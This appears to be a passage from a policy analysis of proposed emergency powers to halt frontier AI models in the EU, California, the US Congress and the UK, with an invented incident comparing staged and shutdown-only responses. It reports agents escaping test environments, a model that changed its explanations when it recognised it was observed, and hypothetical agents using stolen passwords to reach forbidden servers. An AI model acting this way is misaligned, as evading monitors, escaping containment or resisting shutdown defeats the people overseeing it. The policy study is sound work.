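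Most of the leading developers are American, which exposes the Commission to pressure from Washington. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission still fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a competition law for digital markets, according to etailment. But recalling a leading American model would be a much bigger provocation than a fine, which leaves the service running.

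Developers can also threaten to keep models out of Europe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes €1 billion a year in profit from Europe. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so within a year, leaving Europe would cost the developer more than the fine. Leaving would also not cancel a fine for earlier offences. But holding back one new model for six months might cost only €50 million. The developer can credibly threaten to do that, and if it is already willing to hold the model back, it has little to fear from an order to keep the same model off the market.

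### The pace under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has used similar staged powers since 2023 under the Digital Services Act, which also start with requests for information but allow fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, within months of the Act's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

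inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts more than a dozen proceedings, some of them years old, and 20 preliminary findings of a breach. The Commission has fined only three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). It closed one case against Meta after the company promised changes, including an easier way to report illegal content. The Commission says that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. Critics call it too hesitant.

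Given this record, an AI developer has good reason to expect the Commission to ask questions quickly but take a long time to impose a fine, if it imposes one at all. The record also shows that the Commission does eventually punish large companies, which the banks ASIC regulated had less reason to expect of their regulator. The Commission's preliminary findings make escalation more visible than ASIC's settlements did, because other companies can see a case escalate before it ends.

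Slow cases are a bigger problem for AI models than for social networks. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Vergnolle writes that the Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in December 2026. X was still running the same platform, but a developer may have replaced a model several times before a case of that length ends. A fine could still punish the company, but a recall would come too late to prevent harm from the model that prompted the case.

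## Proposals for emergency powers over frontier AI

To avoid such delays, lawmakers outside the EU have looked for powers that would take effect within hours. In October and November 2026, proposals appeared in Sacramento, Washington and London, largely because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments. Most were still outlines or recommendations at the start of December.

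### The proposals and their status

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch" into their models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he asked state agencies how to require one. He released their recommendations on 18 November.

Under California's plan, state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

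The developer would normally act first. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state would step in only when the company could not or would not contain a grave danger. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access.

The state would also gain power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. None of this is law, but state legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them on the proposals.

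Two Democrats and a Republican in Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still collecting comments on the bill's text.

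The FRONTIER Act is further along. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would license private organisations to check how they manage catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for closing safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". In Braithwaite's terms, the July bill had too few intermediate measures in its enforcement pyramid.

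Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have blocked new state obligations on several subjects. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the trade blog Bureau of AI, adds that the revision would create an Office of AI Security and civil penalties for near misses, which would partly meet Fathom's complaint. The sponsors had not published the full text by 29 November. The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

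*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the first of two British proposals. It lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy. One, headed "Power to stop", is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee can only recommend that such a power be created. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models only because developers cooperate, and since it is not a regulator, nothing guarantees action when its assessment differs from the developer's.

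The government had tabled the second proposal in October, as a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models or make the companies run tests, and sanction those that refused. Parliament was due to debate the clause on 26 October. In November the business committee still said Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

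Two other American drafts are more explicit about when and how officials could act. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, sets out a graduated response. Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress in the autumn, would let only a judge stop a model.

Any federal bill needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which Wiblin puts at 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could attract that much support.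 California can pass AI laws without the president's approval, but his administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Five questions about each power

| Proposal | What triggers action? | Who decides? | What comes before shutdown? | How does review or expiry work? | Would anyone test the means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | State officials | Action by the developer, then the least restrictive order | Immediate effect, then a court; ends when the danger passes | Yes, regularly and independently |
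| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Safety frameworks, reports, civil penalties | Sponsors promise due process; text pending | Text pending |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophe, in the July version | Federal government | Outside verification, penalties for near misses | Text pending | Text pending |
| Commons committee | Risk thresholds, which it wants defined | Government, accountable to Parliament | Powers to restrict as well as halt | Would need legislation | Wants enforceable containment |
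| UK clause | Refusal of inspection or testing | Ministers | Inspection and compulsory tests | Judicial review | Tests of models on ministers' demand |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Listed events, or 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security secretary | Limits on access, computing power or single capabilities | Company can petition the secretary | Developers must keep the ability; officials check after an order |
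| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Testing, safety plans, incident reports | A judge rules before the model stops | Regular outside evaluation of developers |

The UK clause differs from the other proposals because it is mainly a power to gather information. A minister who could inspect a model and fine its owner would still lack the authority to stop it from running, which the committee wants.

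California's testing plan may matter as much as its shutdown power. Independent specialists would regularly check that each developer could shut its models down, and that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Without these tests, officials might discover during an emergency that a shutdown order does not work. Developers might also know this beforehand, which would make the threat of an order a weak deterrent.

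The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to disable their models. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes audits, site visits and forensic reviews to confirm that a company has obeyed an order. Those checks would catch a developer that ignored the order, but a drill beforehand is more likely to reveal controls that never worked.

### Supervision before an emergency

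Officials can use an emergency power only if they learn of the emergency, so several proposals include permanent supervision. In California's version, the state would set minimum standards and license independent verification organisations. These organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess models throughout training and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

Under this arrangement, evaluators report what they find without having to weigh the consequences of a shutdown, and officials decide how to respond. Officials may delay, however, as American banking agencies often did even when their examiners knew that a bank was in trouble. Legislators could reduce the delay by requiring a specific mild response to each kind of warning. For example, if an evaluator found that a developer had lost the logs of its agents' actions, the developer would have to stop running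 those agents until it could record their actions again. Officials would still decide whether to take severe steps.

The FRONTIER Act relies on competition between verifiers. Fathom argues that a statute with a fixed test would soon be out of date. The bill therefore sets one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verifiers improve their methods for judging it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work.

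That assumes poor work is discovered. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could have a clean record for years, and developers might prefer to hire it. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, says auditors already feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. California's advisers suggest that officials could assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them. Penalties for near misses would also help, because near misses are common enough to show which verifiers overlook problems.

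Supervision also depends on tests that can measure the danger, and OpenAI's results for its model GPT-6 Astra give reason to doubt that they can. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes in one OpenAI safety test fell from 18.8 percent with an earlier model to 3.4 percent with Astra. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and in tests of evasion the model recognised that it was being observed and changed its explanations. A trigger based only on the first result would have become less likely to activate just as the evidence behind it became less reliable.

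The reporting deadlines in each plan reflect how quickly incidents are expected to develop. California would cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe were imminent. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. These deadlines are short by government standards, but software can attack another company's servers overnight, before a report is due. The developer therefore has to contain an incident in the first hours, and the state's power mainly affects how much effort the developer puts into doing so.

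### A speed limit on self-improvement

Limits on recursive self-improvement would apply before anything had gone wrong. California would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and officials could cap that amount if the work risked catastrophe. Computing power is easier to measure than a model's intentions, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because better methods let a developer achieve more with the same machines.

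On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that could require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also lists risk assessments before training and a government power to block models judged unsafe.

A fixed wait has little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast development. Suppose a developer needs *d* days to build each successor and must then wait *w* days before using it to build the next. In a year it can complete about

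365 ÷ (*d* + *w*)

generations. If each takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait reduces the pace from about 2 generations a year to 1.4. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait reduces the pace from 12 a year to 3. Even a developer that could build a successor instantly would be limited to about 4.

Because the wait is automatic, officials would not have to decide that a particular model was dangerous. They would still need to define what counts as a new model, since a developer could describe a large improvement as a minor update. The plan also assumes that evaluators can learn what they need in 60 to 90 days. If a model can hide its abilities for longer than that, the wait only postpones the problem.

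Some members of Congress think that limiting the pace of AI development is not enough. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. His concern applies to every emergency power, because an order to shut down such a system might be impossible to carry out. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states could build the technology first. They disagree largely about whether AI can be built safely, as Amodei believes it can.

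### An invented incident

This example compares a power with several steps to one that allows only a complete shutdown. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

A developer runs a model that hospitals, banks and shops use every day. At nine on Monday morning, an outside evaluator notices that agents in a test have contacted a server they should not be able to reach. The test was probably set up wrongly, but officials see a 10 percent chance that the agents are out of control. If they are, and nobody acts, they will cause damage of 100 by Tuesday morning and another 300 afterwards. A complete shutdown would stop the agents, because they still run on the developer's machines, but customers would lose 100.

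Officials who can only shut the model down will wait, because the expected damage is 0.1 × 400, or 40, and a shutdown would cost 100. A shutdown would look worthwhile only if the probability of damage were above 25 percent.

Officials with a staged power can order the developer to isolate the test. Isolation costs 2, and the officials expect it to prevent three-quarters of any damage. That reduces the expected damage from 40 to 10, so the order is worth giving on weak evidence.

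On Tuesday morning the logs show that an agent has used a stolen password, and the probability rises to 40 percent. The first group of officials expects another 120 of damage (0.4 × 300) and shuts the model down. The second group expects only 30 (0.4 × 75) because of the isolation. It orders the developer to cut every agent off from the internet, which causes a loss of 20 but should prevent the rest of the damage. Hospitals can still use the model to draft letters, but not to book appointments.

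| What turns out to be true | Total cost, shutdown only | Total cost, staged response |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were out of control | 200 | 47 |
| It was a false alarm | 100 | 22 |

The staged power also changes what the developer does before officials give an order. If officials can only order a shutdown, the developer knows they will probably leave it alone, so it can finish the test and investigate later. If it expects an isolation order soon, it gains little by refusing to isolate the test voluntarily. Braithwaite expected the same effect from the lower layers of his pyramid.

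But the result depends on the lesser steps working. If the isolation and the internet block both fail unnoticed, the agents do all 400 of the damage and the total cost is 422, more than twice the cost under the shutdown-only power. Officials with a staged power therefore need tested controls, a way to check that each step has worked, and permission to skip steps. A fixed order of escalation would also be dangerous if most of the damage came in the first hour.

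Late reporting could also undermine the response. Under California's plan, a developer that found the breach itself could take up to 24 hours to report even an imminent catastrophe. State officials might not hear about it until Tuesday morning, after the first 100 of damage had already happened. In the example, they hear a day earlier because of the evaluator.

### Triggers that nobody can measure

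Bureau of AI objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and that the public summaries do not specify what evidence would meet either standard. California's fuller wording leaves less room for judgement, but officials could still disagree about whether the agents in the example were a serious risk on Monday.

The two more detailed drafts add numerical thresholds, which have their own problems. The Kill Switch Act would let officials act after unintended behaviour by an AI system had caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A court can check whether this has happened, but by then the harm is done. American regulators have had the same problem with bank capital.

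Anthropic's test is instead based on predicted harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger must be foreseeable and near, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale the draft describes. Someone would therefore have to forecast more than $1 billion in damage from an unprecedented event, so the threshold makes the test stricter but not much more objective.

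The better answer is probably the Kill Switch Act's list of events, which includes sabotaging a shutdown instruction and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. These events are observable in principle and can occur before anyone is hurt. The list needs editing because it also includes pursuing a goal the developer never intended, which, read literally, could cover ordinary software faults. Such an event might reasonably justify an inspection or a limit on one capability, and the bill requires orders to be proportionate.

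### Officials with other motives

An official who can stop a company's main product in an afternoon can use the threat of doing so for other purposes, as critics of the June export controls feared. The Homeland Security secretary answers to the president, and California's emergency officials answer to the current governor, who is likely to run for president.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge to suspend a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. Under the draft as Baker Botts describes it, the June order could not have been issued by letter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, although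 Amodei's November outline accepts a wider government role than the October draft seemed to.

In California, a court reviews an order after the government issues it, while Anthropic's draft has the government go to court first. If a judge takes ten days to rule, a mistaken order in California could deprive customers of a harmless model for that time, but under Anthropic's draft a dangerous model could keep running while the government waited.

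Legislators could let an order take effect immediately but have it lapse after, say, three days unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act within the hour, but they would have to defend the order quickly and could not leave it in place indefinitely against a company they disliked. California's promise to lift orders when the danger has passed is a weaker safeguard, because the officials who issued the orders would presumably decide when it had passed.

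Courts do not protect companies from threats that officials make in private and never turn into orders. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and log every request to withdraw a model would help, because a company could then point to a request made without safety evidence.

### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting down a model would harm the hospitals and banks that rely on it, so officials would hesitate to do it. The European Commission would probably hesitate to order a recall for the same reason. Wide adoption therefore weakens the threat of a shutdown for the models that matter most.

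The Kill Switch Act tries to reduce the harm from a shutdown by requiring developers to notify users where possible. It could also require them to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This would make a shutdown order less harmful and more credible. Switching to an earlier version works only if that version does not share the fault and has enough capacity, which developers could test in a drill. Bureau of AI suggests that companies using other firms' models should also work out how an order would affect them.

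The business committee instead replies that firms will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that the recent incidents have damaged trust. On this view, a power to stop models helps the businesses that depend on them. That may be right for a bank choosing its first AI supplier, but a bank that already relies on a model could reasonably fear an order to stop it more than the danger that prompted the order.

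### Models that nobody can recall

All these powers work best on a model that its developer runs as a service. Once a developer has published a model's weights and thousands of people have copies, an order to the developer cannot stop those people from using it. California's report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

A shutdown power therefore cannot work against an open-weight model from the day the model is released. The government can still fine the developer or restrict its next model, but neither step removes the copies already released.

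The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if the company operates its system, offers it to outside users as a service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only published a model's weights would be exempt. Exempting models that can't be switched off rewards developers for making them.

Frequent shutdowns of hosted models could also lead customers to switch to open-weight models. Tom's Hardware points out that these are cheaper, can be adapted, and run on machines the customer controls. A hospital that has lost one model to a government order could prefer a copy that no one else can withdraw.

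Open models also limit what a shutdown can achieve. In September Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that gap holds for a dangerous ability, stopping the closed model would allow a few months to repair software or prepare other defences. That time could be valuable, but the ability would still become available through open models.

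The obvious remedy is to act before release. *Guardrails for growth* treats the lack of a power to stop a model as a separate gap from missing safety evidence before release and the need for stronger safeguards when release is irreversible. A legislature could, for example, require developers to run a very capable model as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights. Officials would keep the power to stop the model while they learned how people used it.

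Such a rule would delay research by people who need the weights, and it would favour large companies that have their own servers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many people's fears about AI are genuine, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the argument, since cheaper open models threaten their business. That conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else write the thresholds, but published models would still be hard to recall.

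### Developers in other countries

Many open-weight models come from China, and American firms make most of the leading closed ones. Almost every developer that Britain might want to deter is abroad. The business committee says so, and Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own.

The UK clause reaches foreign developers through their British users. If an energy company or data centre in Britain relied on a model, the bill could cover the model and its developer as a critical supplier. Ministers might not be able to make a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou switch anything off, but they have authority over the British firms that use its products. That gives them some leverage over a developer that wants British customers, but almost none over one that publishes its weights for free.

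Smith worries that the clause will slow Britain's access to models it needs, including for cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU, and she blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law during that period, so the 7 percent must have had other causes, and the figures don't measure how much a new power would add. Her complaint that the clause received too little scrutiny is harder to answer, because the government added it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving probably one day to examine a power over companies anywhere in the world.

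American states face a milder version of the problem. California has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic because they are based there, but a shutdown order could also affect users in other states and countries who have no vote in California. The business committee wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how to do so. A convention could commit the country where a developer is based to act when another country reports a dangerous model. Until one exists, Britain would have to ask the American or Chinese government to stop the model, or order its own hospitals and power companies to stop using it.
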